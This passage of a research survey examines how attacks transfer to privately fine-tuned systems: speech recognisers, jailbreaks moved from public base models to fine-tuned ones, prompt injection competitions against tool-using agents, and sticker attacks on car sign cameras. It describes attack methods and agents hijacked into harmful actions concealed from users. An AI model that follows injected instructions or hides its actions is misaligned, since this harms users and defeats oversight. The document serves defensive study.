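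Cleaning the audio before recognition worked less well than the full training method. On Polish with one of the Whisper models, a standard noise remover left the error rate under attack at 64.2%. A stronger purification method reduced it to 51.8% but more than doubled the error rate on unaltered speech, to 23.1%. With the full training method, the error rate was 24.2% under attack and 12.0% on unaltered speech.

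### An attacker who copies the defence

These results are for an attacker who uses only the public base model. Nafez and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack by someone who knows the training method but has neither the target model nor its training data. This attacker trains a surrogate from the same base model with the same method, using public audiobook recordings, and prepares attacks on it.

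The table averages word error rates over the six combinations of language and model that the researchers tested against both attackers. These combinations cover Polish and Portuguese and three of the base models, so the averages differ from those for all 12 targets.

| How the target was trained | No attack | Attack from base model | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 17.2% | 37.6% | 45.0% |
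| Attacks on the base model only | 15.2% | 23.0% | 56.7% |
| Base attacks and stable representations | 15.2% | 21.2% | 56.0% |
| Base attacks and mixed gradients | 15.9% | 26.6% | 44.5% |
| All three measures | 15.8% | 24.0% | 43.1% |

Training only against the base model protects well against an attacker who uses that model, but poorly against an adaptive attacker, who copies the defence. Adding mixed gradients lowers the error rate under the adaptive attack by about 12 points but raises it under the simpler attack by 3 or 4. The better choice therefore depends on which attacker is more likely.

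Against the adaptive attacker, the full method is only 1.9 points better than ordinary adversarial training. The researchers did not repeat the training runs to estimate random variation, so this difference is weak evidence that the method is better there. Its advantage against the simpler attacker is much larger and appears for every model and language.

Keeping the training recordings private helped only a little. Training the attacker's surrogate on the target's data raised the error rate by about another 4.5 points in each of the four combinations tested. A white-box attack added a further 8 to 9 points. For one Whisper model on Polish, the error rate was 24.2% under the attack from the base model, 44.1% under the adaptive attack, 48.6% when the attacker also had the training data, and 57.5% under the white-box attack. Most of the increase came from copying the defence, which an attacker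 can do without stealing anything if the maker uses a published method.

### How both findings can be true

The copies of DeepSpeech were trained separately, and the researchers counted an attack as successful only if it produced the attacker's exact sentence. In *TransferBreaker*, the targets started as copies of the attacker's surrogate, and every wrong word added to the measured damage. Both differences favour transfer in the later study, because models with a shared origin are more likely to make the same errors, and a recording can ruin a transcript without producing the attacker's sentence.

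Olivier and Raj tested both kinds of attack on related and unrelated recognisers, and their results support this explanation. Untargeted attacks did far more damage between related models, and targeted attacks partly transferred only between related models. But the unrelated models also differed in design, so these tests can't separate the effect of ancestry from that of design. Measuring the word error rate of the DeepSpeech copies on each other's altered recordings would help separate the two, since those models shared a design but not their trained weights.

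The claim that shared ancestry accounts for most of the difference between the early and late findings is therefore an inference. So is the proposed mechanism, that fine-tuning leaves much of the base model's response to sound unchanged. The mechanism fits the small benefit of 1,000 hours of training, but error rates alone can't confirm it.

Nafez and colleagues also did not test whether an attacker could make a privately fine-tuned recogniser output a chosen sentence. The partial success on wav2vec 2.0 suggests this may be possible for some models, but a voice assistant that receives half a command may do nothing.

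The evidence is more worrying for services that transcribe uploaded files than for devices that listen through a microphone. Someone who wants a recording to escape a keyword search, content moderation or a compliance check only has to make the transcript unreliable. An attack on a microphone device would also have to work after the altered audio has been played through a loudspeaker into a room, which can weaken or distort the alteration.

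## Language models fine-tuned for one task

Organisations that want an assistant for customer service, medicine or programming often fine-tune a public language model on their own data and keep the result private. Outsiders can't inspect the private model, but they can download the public one and use it to develop jailbreaks. In tests, many of these jailbreaks still worked on the fine-tuned models, much as altered recordings still fooled speech recognisers built on public models. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, so a private model may answer plainly worded harmful requests that the public one would refuse.

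### Jailbreaks prepared on the public base

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, started with eight public chat models of about 7 to 13 billion parameters, which their developers had already trained to refuse harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned each model separately on each of five public datasets (two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of mathematics problems) to produce 40 target models. The attacker had full access to the base model but could not query the target and did not know its training data.

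Their transfer success rate is the share of all prepared prompts that work on both the base model and the target. A prompt that works only on the target counts as a failure.

The researchers first used GCG, a standard automated search for jailbreak prompts, on each base model and tested the prompts it found on the fine-tuned versions of every base model. Prompts found on a target's own base transferred better than those found on unrelated bases. The table gives a related comparison. Its second set of GCG prompts came from Llama 2 7B and Vicuna, a public model made from Llama 2. The last column shows results for the researchers' own attack, which searches for prompts that jailbreak the base model and also have internal features associated with transfer. Each figure is an average over five fine-tuned models.

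| Base of the target | GCG on the same base | GCG on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna | New attack on the same base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.4% | 40.2% | 69.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.4% | 0.6% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4% | 1.4% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.2% | 19.0% | 89.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 17.8% | 9.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.0% | 2.8% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 24.4% | 9.8% | 67.2% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 39.6% | 21.8% | 85.6% |

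Excluding Llama 2 7B, the GCG prompts transferred an average of 21.5% of the time from the target's own base model and 9.2% from the other two models. DeepSeek was the only exception. For Llama 2 7B, using two related models worked better than using one, as it did with jailbreak images.

Fine-tuning protected the targets more against GCG than against the new attack. Dividing the transfer rates by the success rates on the base models gives a rough estimate of the share of prompts that worked on a base model and also worked on its fine-tuned versions. This share was between 36% and 56% for GCG and between 67% and 89% for the new attack.

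The new attack also depended less on knowing the right base. Prompts prepared on an unrelated base often transferred more than 60% of the time, although those prepared on the right base usually did better. A company that hides which public model it started from therefore gains some protection, but not much against this attack.

Two other common changes, compressing the models and adding a watermark to their output, left the transfer rates about the same. Further training on human preferences lowered them moderately, to between 54% and 76%. On two larger models, each with 70 billion parameters, the new attack transferred 52% to 64% of the time. But the researchers adapted those two only with LoRA, the lighter form of fine-tuning, so it is unclear how well the attack would work on a fully fine-tuned large model.

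All the base models date from 2023 or 2024, and most are small by the standards of 2026. The fine-tuning was also light, with a single pass through each dataset. On one model, more passes and different learning rates hardly changed the result, but that test used a public dataset of general instructions. A company with a large, unusual private dataset might change its model more.

A language model judged which answers were harmful. To check its judgments, two people read 50 answers that it had counted as successes for one target model. They found that 37 (74%) contained specific, usable harmful content, while the other 13 were vague or incomplete. The new attack's success rate on that model was 69%, so the rate for usable harmful answers would be closer to 51%. The check covered only answers the judge had counted as successes, so it can't show how many harmful answers the judge missed.

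### Predicting which prompts will transfer

Katzir and Elovici had argued that transferred attacks are a limited threat because an attacker can't tell which ones will work. Tan and colleagues tried to predict this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states. They proceeded as follows:

1. They prepared jailbreak prompts on the base model and recorded its internal state h, a list of numbers, at each layer for each prompt.
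2. They tried the prompts on several fine-tuned versions of the base and noted which worked on both models.
3. For each layer, they fitted weights w and a constant b so that w · h + b tended to be positive for prompts that transferred and negative for the rest.
4. They tested the probe on a fine-tuned version that they had left out of the fitting.

The probe never uses the target's internal states. An attacker can fit it on fine-tuned versions that they make themselves or download from a public site.

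For Llama 2 7B, the probe's accuracy settled at about 75% or higher from roughly the 15th layer onwards, even when the left-out model was fine-tuned for mathematics and the others for following instructions. How good that accuracy is depends on the mix of test prompts. If half of them transferred, random guessing would score 50%. But only about a quarter of the GCG prompts transferred for this model, so always predicting failure would also score about 75% on an unselected set.

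The attack results are better evidence that the probes found something useful. The transfer rate on one target rose from 56% to 66% when the probes had more influence over the search. Since the rate was already 56% with little guidance from the probes, much of the attack's strength probably came from being better at jailbreaking the base model.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) reached a compatible conclusion in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, finding that transfer depends on how strongly a prompt jailbreaks the surrogate and how similarly the two models represent text. They also increased transfer by training the surrogate on the target's answers to harmless questions. Anyone with ordinary access to a private assistant could collect such answers.

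### Disguising the base before fine-tuning

Tan and colleagues also propose a defence, PGP-Guard, in which the developer secretly changes the base model's weights before fine-tuning it as usual. One step reorders units inside the network, and another multiplies some weights by random factors and divides matching weights by the same factors. The changes cancel out, so the altered model gives the same answers as the public one.

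Across the eight base models, the defence reduced the new attack's transfer rate from 63–89% to 16–34%. None of the six existing defences tested, which included adding 1,000 examples of refusals to the training data, brought the rate below 47% for any base model.

The reported effect on task performance was small. Accuracy on mathematics problems was 28.3% without the defence and 29.3% with it. On one programming dataset, the share of answers that were valid Python code fell from 83.1% to 80.0%. On another dataset, a similar measure fell from 100% to 96.1%.

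The size of the benefit is surprising, because before fine-tuning the rearranged model gives the same answers as the original and is vulnerable to the same jailbreak prompts. Reordering shouldn't help after fine-tuning either, because ordinary full fine-tuning treats the units alike and should produce a reordered copy of the same fine-tuned model. Rescaling could matter, since the same training step changes a small weight proportionally more than a large one. Fine-tuning a rescaled model may therefore produce one that answers differently. Testing reordering and rescaling separately would show whether rescaling explains the result, and a company should want to see that test before relying on the defence.

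The protection also depends on secrecy. An attacker who guessed a random rearrangement and fine-tuned a surrogate from it reached an average best rate of 29.9% over ten attempts, each taking about 12 hours of graphics-processor time. The researchers acknowledge that someone who obtained the protected model's weights could approximate the secret.

### Refusals lost through harmless training

Tan and colleagues count only prompts that also work on the base model, so they would miss a private model that answers requests its base refuses. Qi and colleagues first showed in 2023 that fine-tuning can cause this even when the training data is harmless. According to *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), they found that fine-tuning on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, reduced refusals, and that as few as ten deliberately harmful examples could jailbreak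 a model.

Later studies confirm that fine-tuning can make models refuse fewer harmful requests, but the size of the effect varies widely. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), refusal rates fell to between 62% and 67% after fine-tuning on medical exam questions, and to about the same level after fine-tuning on general instructions. Yet when Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on Alpaca, the models still refused nearly all harmful requests that came without a jailbreak.

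The format of the data may matter as well as its subject. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites evidence that harmless examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematics tend to do the most damage to safety. Screening the training data for harmful content would not remove these examples.

Medical models fine-tuned from the same base can differ widely in how often they give unsafe answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, tested 15 models on 1,100 dangerous medical questions about topics such as poisoning and overdose, many of them framed as plausible professional queries. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a public chat model, gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the questions. Of two medical models fine-tuned from it, UltraMedical gave unsafe answers to 61.2% and the other to 4.8%. A language model scored the answers and agreed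 with human reviewers on 91% of a sample of 200 questions, so scoring errors are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Another medical model, Aloe, gave unsafe answers to 23.9% of the questions. The model it was fine-tuned from did so for 59.7%, so Li, Sun and colleagues present Aloe as a case where fine-tuning improved safety, and they credit the safety examples in its training data. However, that earlier model was the base version of Llama 3.1, which had not been trained to act as a chat assistant. Aloe was still far less safe than the public chat version.

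*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports the opposite for the same two model families, with UltraMedical safer after medical fine-tuning and Aloe less safe. A different baseline might explain the result for Aloe, but not the one for UltraMedical. One test also used medical questions, while the other involved controlling a robot. A good result on one safety test may therefore be a poor guide to the same model's safety in another use.

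*TRIDENT* (2025) tested models in finance, medicine and law, and found that several specialised models had the lowest safety scores, particularly in law and finance.

One likely reason is that training on questions and answers rewards a model for answering and includes no examples of refusing. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined how fine-tuning had changed the internals of a medical version of Llama 2. They used a refusal direction, roughly the difference between a model's average internal state on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. At the layer they examined, the signal along this direction was about a quarter weaker than in the base model. Nearly all of the loss came from earlier layers rather than from that layer's own weights.

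### Restoring refusals

Chhabra and colleagues use the base model's refusal direction to repair the fine-tuned one. They call the method SPECTRA. It changes the weights of one layer directly, without further training, so that an output h becomes

h + α (r · Πh) r

Here r is the base model's refusal direction, α sets the strength of the repair, and Πh is the part of h that lies in the directions most active on harmful prompts. If a harmless question produces little activity in those directions, Πh is close to zero and the output barely changes. A harmful request should produce more activity, which pushes the model towards refusing.

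The researchers tested five public models fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. The table shows how often the models answered harmful requests from their own field and how often GCG jailbreaks succeeded.

| Model | Harmful requests, before | Harmful requests, after | GCG, before | GCG, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, finance | 71.8% | 7.0% | 66% | 1% |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 20.0% | 5.4% | 36% | 0% |
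| Llama 2, medicine | 28.8% | 11.6% | 31% | 6% |
| Llama 2, law | 17.0% | 6.5% | 66% | 43% |
| Llama 2, finance | 8.5% | 7.1% | 62% | 47% |

For law and finance, the repair worked much better on the Gemma models than on the Llama models. It had little effect on ordinary use. On 1,000 harmless instructions, wrongful refusals rose by at most 1.3 percentage points. The largest loss on any general test was 5 points, for the Gemma finance model. The researchers adjusted the strength of the repair for each model, so a developer who didn't do this might see weaker results.

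The method works because fine-tuning leaves much of the base model's internal structure in place, which is probably also why jailbreaks transfer. An attacker with the public base can compute the same refusal direction and look for prompts that avoid it. Chhabra and colleagues expect that sufficiently adaptive attacks could bypass the repair. In speech recognition, a defence built only on the public base was similarly weak against an attacker who copied it.

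Developers can also try to preserve refusals during fine-tuning. The method in *RefusalGuard* kept refusal rates high, with slightly lower performance on the new task. But *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that such methods can fail as fine-tuning makes more passes through the data. Developers therefore need to test refusals on the final model, even if an earlier version passed.

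### Filters around the model

Most of these tests sent prompts straight to a model, but a commercial product may also screen requests for harmful content. Li, Sun and colleagues found that putting Llama Guard, a small public filter, in front of a medical model called OpenBioLLM reduced its rate of unsafe answers to the dangerous questions from 61.8% to 0.1%. OpenAI's moderation service missed more than half of the questions and reduced the rate only to 34.0%.

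Llama Guard also blocked between 6% and 7% of 1,000 harmless clinical questions. It returned only a refusal, so users lost the safe advice a good model would have given. With the filter in place, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score for safe and helpful answers to the dangerous questions fell from 96.2% to 1.3%.

These questions were not jailbreaks, so the results don't show how well the filters would stop a transferred attack. Tan and colleagues found that a filter that rejects unnatural text stopped none of their prompts, but they did not test a filter for harmful content. With such a filter in place, the attacker would need a prompt that gets past both the filter and the model. If the filter is a public model, as Llama Guard is, the attacker can practise on it too.

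## Language-model agents with tools

A company can customise a language model without changing its weights. It can write instructions for the model, give it documents to consult and connect it to tools such as an email account, a web browser or a command terminal. The result is an AI agent, a system in which the model works through a task in several steps and decides which tool to use at each step. A hotel's booking agent and a bank's payment agent may run on the same model. If they do, and one resists an attack better than the other, the reason is probably how the companies customised them.

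These surroundings also expose agents to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Suppose someone asks a shopping agent to summarise customer reviews of a kettle, and an attacker has written in one review that any AI reading it should finish with a pancake recipe. The company's instructions, the user's request and the reviews all reach the model as text. If the model treats the attacker's line as a request instead of as part of a review, the user gets a summary followed by a recipe.

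Unlike a jailbreak, an injected instruction may ask for something ordinary, such as sending an email, which is harmful only because the user didn't want it sent. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore gives limited protection. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) explains that an attacker need only publish something and wait for an agent to fetch it.

### Hijacking an agent without the user noticing

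*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports the results of a public competition run by Gray Swan, a US company that tests the security of AI models. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools such as a calendar, agents that write code, and agents that operate a computer through its screen.

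In each scenario, participants saw a prepared conversation and wrote text that the agent would read, for example in an email or a product review. The text had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and hide it from the user. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to post a five-star review. Participants had to make it post a one-star review and tell the user that the five-star review was online. The organisers required concealment because users often see only an agent's final answer, and a user who notices nothing can't undo the damage.

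An attempt counted as successful only if it satisfied two judges, a program and a language model. The program checked the agent's action, for example by comparing its tool call with the one the attacker was supposed to cause. The language model scored the agent's final response against criteria written for the scenario, such as whether the agent showed any awareness of the hidden instruction. The language model was not given the injected text or the agent's reasoning.

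The success rate, as a share of all attempts on a model, ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents took the harmful action more often than that. Gemini 2.5 Pro took it in about 16% of attempts and satisfied the second judge in about 53% of those cases. Claude Opus 4.5 satisfied the second judge in only 24% of such cases, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. The rate of harmful actions is more relevant to a company whose agent makes payments, because the money is gone even if the agent mentions the payment afterwards.

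Success rates also varied by type of agent. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents that called tools, 3.1% on those that operated a computer and 2.5% on those that wrote code. The organisers suspect that the coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, more closely resembled the models' safety training. The ranking varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost twice as vulnerable when operating a computer (16.2%) as when calling tools (8.9%), so a company can't assume that a model's result in one role will hold in another.

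### From one model to another

To measure transfer between models, the organisers reran a selection of 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model and one of the weakest, worked 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models, but 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Claude Opus 4.5. CAISI, the US government centre that helped to analyse the data, concludes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that attacks transfer readily from robust models to weaker ones but not the other way round.

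The organisers think that attacks on robust models exploit general weaknesses in how language models follow instructions, while attacks on weak models often rely on simpler tricks. Selection may explain part of the pattern, because only a strong attack can beat a robust model, and a strong attack is likely to beat weaker models too. That would fit Angell and colleagues' finding that a jailbreak's strength on the surrogate helps predict whether it transfers.

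The range of 44% to 81% is uncertain. Each rate is based on only 44 attacks, which gives a margin of error of up to about 15 percentage points, and those attacks came from only 13 scenarios. Attacks also didn't always work when repeated on the same model, so one failed attempt on another model doesn't show that the model is immune.

The overall transfer figures are probably too high for robust targets, because the organisers included attacks that had originally beaten the target itself. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 2.5% of the whole set, or about 67 attacks. At least half of the 44 attacks that had originally beaten it worked again, so its failure rate on attacks that had originally beaten other models was at most about 1.7%.

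The organisers also published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. They chose these attacks because none had transferred, so the number is weak evidence of how often attacks on Qwen fail on other models.

The results suggest that choosing a robust model gives a company considerable protection against attacks prepared on weaker models. This protection comes from the model's developer rather than the company's customisation. A company that builds on a weak model gets little safety from being an unfamiliar target, because attacks practised on a more robust model are likely to work on it too. An attacker who knows which commercial model a product uses can usually rent the same one, and the attack then only has to transfer to the product's tools, instructions and documents.

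### From one scenario to another

The organisers searched the successful attacks for groups with nearly identical wording that worked in at least three scenarios. The largest group contained 63 attacks, which differed by a sentence or a few words and worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Those 63 successes cover at most a third of the 189 possible combinations of these models and scenarios. The group with the next-widest reach worked in eight scenarios.

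A single participant wrote all 63 attacks, adapting the same idea to half of the scenarios with little effort. Giving an agent an unusual job therefore doesn't protect it reliably, though it may still change which attacks work best. When the organisers ranked broader strategies by success rate, the top-three lists for tool use, coding and computer use had only one strategy in common.

Two security tests by companies suggest that attacks can work across domains, though neither measured transfer between scenarios directly. Cohen and Simon Segal (2026), in *ENT-IPI Bench*, tested eight models as business agents in 147 scenarios from seven industries, and every model failed in most of them. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a contest between 22 teams and argues that testers should look for techniques that work in many domains instead of testing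 one domain at a time. All the teams used the same open model, so the contest can't show whether such techniques work on other models.

Instructions written for a particular agent can help block attacks carried over from other models. In LLMail-Inject, an earlier contest on a simulated email assistant, participants tried to get past several defences. They attacked two models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini (Microsoft, *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject*, 2025). Russinovich later replayed successful messages from the contest on other models. Removing the scenario's protective instructions raised the success rate from 7.0% to 25.4%, so the instructions had stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. However, the participants had not written these messages for the new models, and an attacker who could practise on those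 models might find wording that the instructions don't stop.

Russinovich also proposes a defence that subtracts a fixed list of numbers from a model's internal state whenever the model processes a tool's output, which makes it less likely to treat that output as an instruction. On a public set of agent tasks, this reduced the share of hijacked runs from between 10% and 49% to between 0.6% and 7.9%, depending on the model. The developer has to work out these numbers separately for each model, although an attacker can often use the same text on several. This fits Gupta and colleagues' distinction between a model's inputs, which other models can also process, and its internal representations, which they don't share.

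### How the competition's rules affected the results

Participants could see the whole conversation, including the user's request, whereas someone who plants text on a web page usually doesn't know which agents will read it or why. The organisers therefore regard their attack success rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single injection. But they didn't test attacks that build up over several steps, which might succeed more often.

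Participants could also take an attack that had worked on one model and reuse it on another. This may have inflated the transfer rates, especially for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5. If someone developed an attack on weaker models and then beat Opus with it, the organisers would have counted it as an attack on Opus, and it would have been likely to succeed when later tried on the weaker models. Successful attacks on at least two models rose sharply at about the time participants discovered the most widely applicable attacks.

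The organisers switched off extended reasoning for most models. They tested Kimi K2 both ways, and 30% of the replayed attacks succeeded with reasoning, compared with 35% without it. The effect may be larger elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that reasoning roughly halved the 88% success rate of attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast. Those attacks came from the user over several turns, so the result may not apply to attacks that use hidden instructions.

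The organisers also asked some vendors to turn off the filters normally used with their models. The rates therefore describe models with simulated tools, and a finished product might do better. Anthropic, whose models did best, had proposed the competition and advised on its design, which is a possible source of bias. But participants didn't know which model they were attacking, and the more vulnerable models did not systematically attract more attackers.

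### Why an earlier competition reported nearly 100%

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly all agents broke their rules within 10 to 100 queries. Most of the difference between this result and the rates of 0.5% to 8.5% comes from what the two studies counted, so the comparison doesn't show that agents became far safer within a year.

The earlier competition took place in March and April 2025. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. This success rate of 3.4% is almost the same as the 3.2% in the later competition. The figure of nearly 100% is the share of scenarios in which a model failed at least once when tested on a benchmark of 4,700 attacks that had already succeeded in the competition. With one attack per scenario, models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten, most models failed in nearly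 all of them.

Even ordinary attempts add up. At 3.4% each, 100 independent attempts would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

In the later competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37 scenarios that the organisers counted after setting aside four from a pilot round, while Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 13, or 35%. In 2025 every model had failed in every scenario. The apparent progress, at least for the best model, may partly be because Claude Opus 4.5 faced only about 12,000 attempts, compared with an average of more than 80,000 per model in 2025, and because the attacks on it also had to remain hidden from the user.

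In 2025, unlike in 2026, participants could also attack by talking to the agent directly. The reported success rate was 5.7% for these direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones, which hid instructions in the agent's material. Both rates are higher than the overall 3.4% per attempt, so they must use a different denominator, and the 27.1% can't be compared with the 2026 rates.

The results of the two competitions agree more closely on transfer. In 2025, too, attacks that worked on robust models were the most likely to work on other models, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, says that 15% to 50% of the attacks transferred to other models.

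### Results on newer models

The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. A single attack had a 0.2% probability of succeeding against Claude Opus 5, and 15 attempts had a 2.0% probability of at least one success.

In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that includes indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan says it funds the tracker independently of the developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives some of the results, also for 15 attacks, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds one for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

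| Model | Hijacked within 15 attacks | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | The Space Lab |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | The Space Lab |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | The Space Lab |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Fakti.bg |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | iAfrica |

The two sets of results may come from different attacks, so small differences between them mean little, but the gap between the best closed models and the weakest open ones is much too large to dismiss. The gap matters for customisation because companies that want to run and adapt a model themselves need an open one. Developers' own figures are harder to compare because the main developers use different tests, as VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* shows.

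Low success rates on a fixed set of attacks may also overstate how well a model resists new ones. After the 2026 competition, the organisers gave developers the attacks that had worked on their models, and the developers could then train the models to resist those specific attacks. An attacker who adapts to the target can succeed much more often. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to do this. In a replica of the competition, it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios that it had not trained on, while human participants had succeeded in a small share of them.

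Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily defend it better against new ones. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used two automated tools to attack a small model, then retrained one copy of it on each tool's successful attacks. They tested both copies with three new attacks on 40 tasks where the original model was known to be weak. The copy trained on 7,132 attacks failed on up to 19 tasks, and the copy trained on 4,282 failed on up to 11. The test was small, but the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. The researchers attribute this to the tools mostly rewording a few techniques, so that the larger collection contained more versions of the same attacks.

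### What a diverted agent can still do

Limiting an agent's tools changes what an injected instruction can do, though it doesn't make the model less likely to follow one. If the shopping agent can only read reviews and write summaries, a hidden instruction can spoil the summary or mislead the user. If the agent can also place orders, the same instruction could make it buy the wrong kettle. An agent that can read private emails and send messages could leak the emails to a stranger. Removing either ability would block that leak.

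OpenAI tested its automated attacker on an AI agent that managed a vending machine in the company's office. The attacker practised in a simulation, and its attacks then worked on the real machine. It made the agent cut the price of one item to $0.50, the lowest price the system allowed. That limit prevented the agent from giving the item away, but the attacker also made it list an expensive new item at the same price. A minimum price based on what each item had cost would have reduced that loss. The attacker also got the agent to cancel another customer's order, which checking who made the request might have prevented.

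A list of permitted tools has a similar gap, because an attack can misuse a tool on the list. Russinovich distinguishes attacks that make an agent call a tool of the attacker's choice from those that alter a detail in a legitimate call. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, for instance, an injection might change only the account number. The agent needs the payment tool for this task, so the system also needs to restrict the details of the call, perhaps by allowing payments only to approved accounts. Russinovich's defence stopped 13 of 18 attacks that altered a detail, a weaker result than against attacks that called the wrong tool.

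Some agents have to follow instructions in the documents they read. A user may tell an agent to carry out the steps in a support ticket, and an attacker may have written one of those steps. If the model ignored every instruction it found, it couldn't do the job. Russinovich excludes such cases from the scope of his defence and argues that the surrounding system has to track who is authorised to request what.

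Anthropic has tested a combination of safeguards on a browser agent. According to The Space Lab, attacks on Claude Opus 5 without these safeguards succeeded 3.70% of the time. None succeeded in 129 scenarios after Anthropic added software that scans what the model reads for injections and a separate classifier that reviews risky actions before the agent takes them. This result doesn't show how much each safeguard contributed, and it is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%.

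Safeguards can also stop an agent from doing its work. The detection tool PromptGuard discards any email or document it flags, including the information the agent needed. Help Net Security reports that in one test, an agent protected this way completed only about 16% of its users' tasks while under attack.

A company can instead require the user to approve important actions, such as payments. The 2026 competition shows why the approval request should come from the software around the agent and display the actual recipient and amount. If the agent writes the request, an attacker who has diverted the agent may also be able to make it misdescribe the payment.

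## Traffic-sign cameras and laser sensors in production cars

In cars, as in AI agents, the parts around a learned model affect how much damage an attack on the model can do. Because a car remembers traffic signs, it is harder to hide a real sign from it, but easier to make it register a false one. Newer laser sensors vary the timing or form of their pulses, which blocked attacks developed on an older sensor, though other attacks remain possible.

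### Published attacks on four production cars

Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Under an agreement with the makers, they say only that the cars are among five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs, and one recognised both.

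Wang and colleagues chose three attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from detectors: RP2 (2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). All three had already transferred between academic detectors in physical tests. None of the original teams had released its code, so the researchers rebuilt the attacks and checked them on academic detectors under the original conditions. RP2 succeeded 60.5% of the time (63.5% in the original paper), SIB 84.5% (originally 60.5%) and FTE 98.7% (originally 98.8%). Errors in the rebuilt attacks are therefore unlikely to explain their later failures.

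The researchers prepared each attack on two public detectors of different types, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. There were five pairings of car and sign across the four cars, so three attacks prepared on two detectors gave 30 combinations. The researchers tested each combination three times by driving the car past the altered sign at 5 mph on the roof of an empty parking structure. They counted an attack as successful if the car did not display a stop sign before reaching it, or a speed limit sign when passing it. When the signs had no stickers, the cars displayed them on every drive.

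| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The overall success rate was 6.67% (two successes in 30), compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The true rate is uncertain with so few successes, but the published rates were clearly poor predictors of results on a car. FTE never worked, although it had the highest published rate and its developers had reported success on an unnamed production car. RP2 worked on all three drives in one combination, despite having the lowest published rate.

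Both successful attacks were on the stop sign, in the one car that recognised both types of sign. RP2 worked on that car only when prepared on Faster R-CNN as the surrogate, and SIB only when prepared on YOLO v5. An evaluator who tested only the opposite pairings would have missed the car's vulnerability to both attacks.

Wang and colleagues could not establish why this car was more vulnerable than many academic detectors. They suggest that its maker may have tuned the detector to avoid false alarms, or that newer detector designs take a long time to reach cars. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by all five brands, including the one they did not test.

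### Signs that stay in memory

While looking for the reason for so many failures, the researchers discovered a design they call spatial memorisation. Once the car detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until it has passed that position, however long that takes.

Researchers tested whether cars keep responding to a traffic sign after it is removed. They parked a car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, then took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the spot where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there, in every trial. Ordinary object tracking, which follows an object from one video frame to the next, typically drops it within three seconds.

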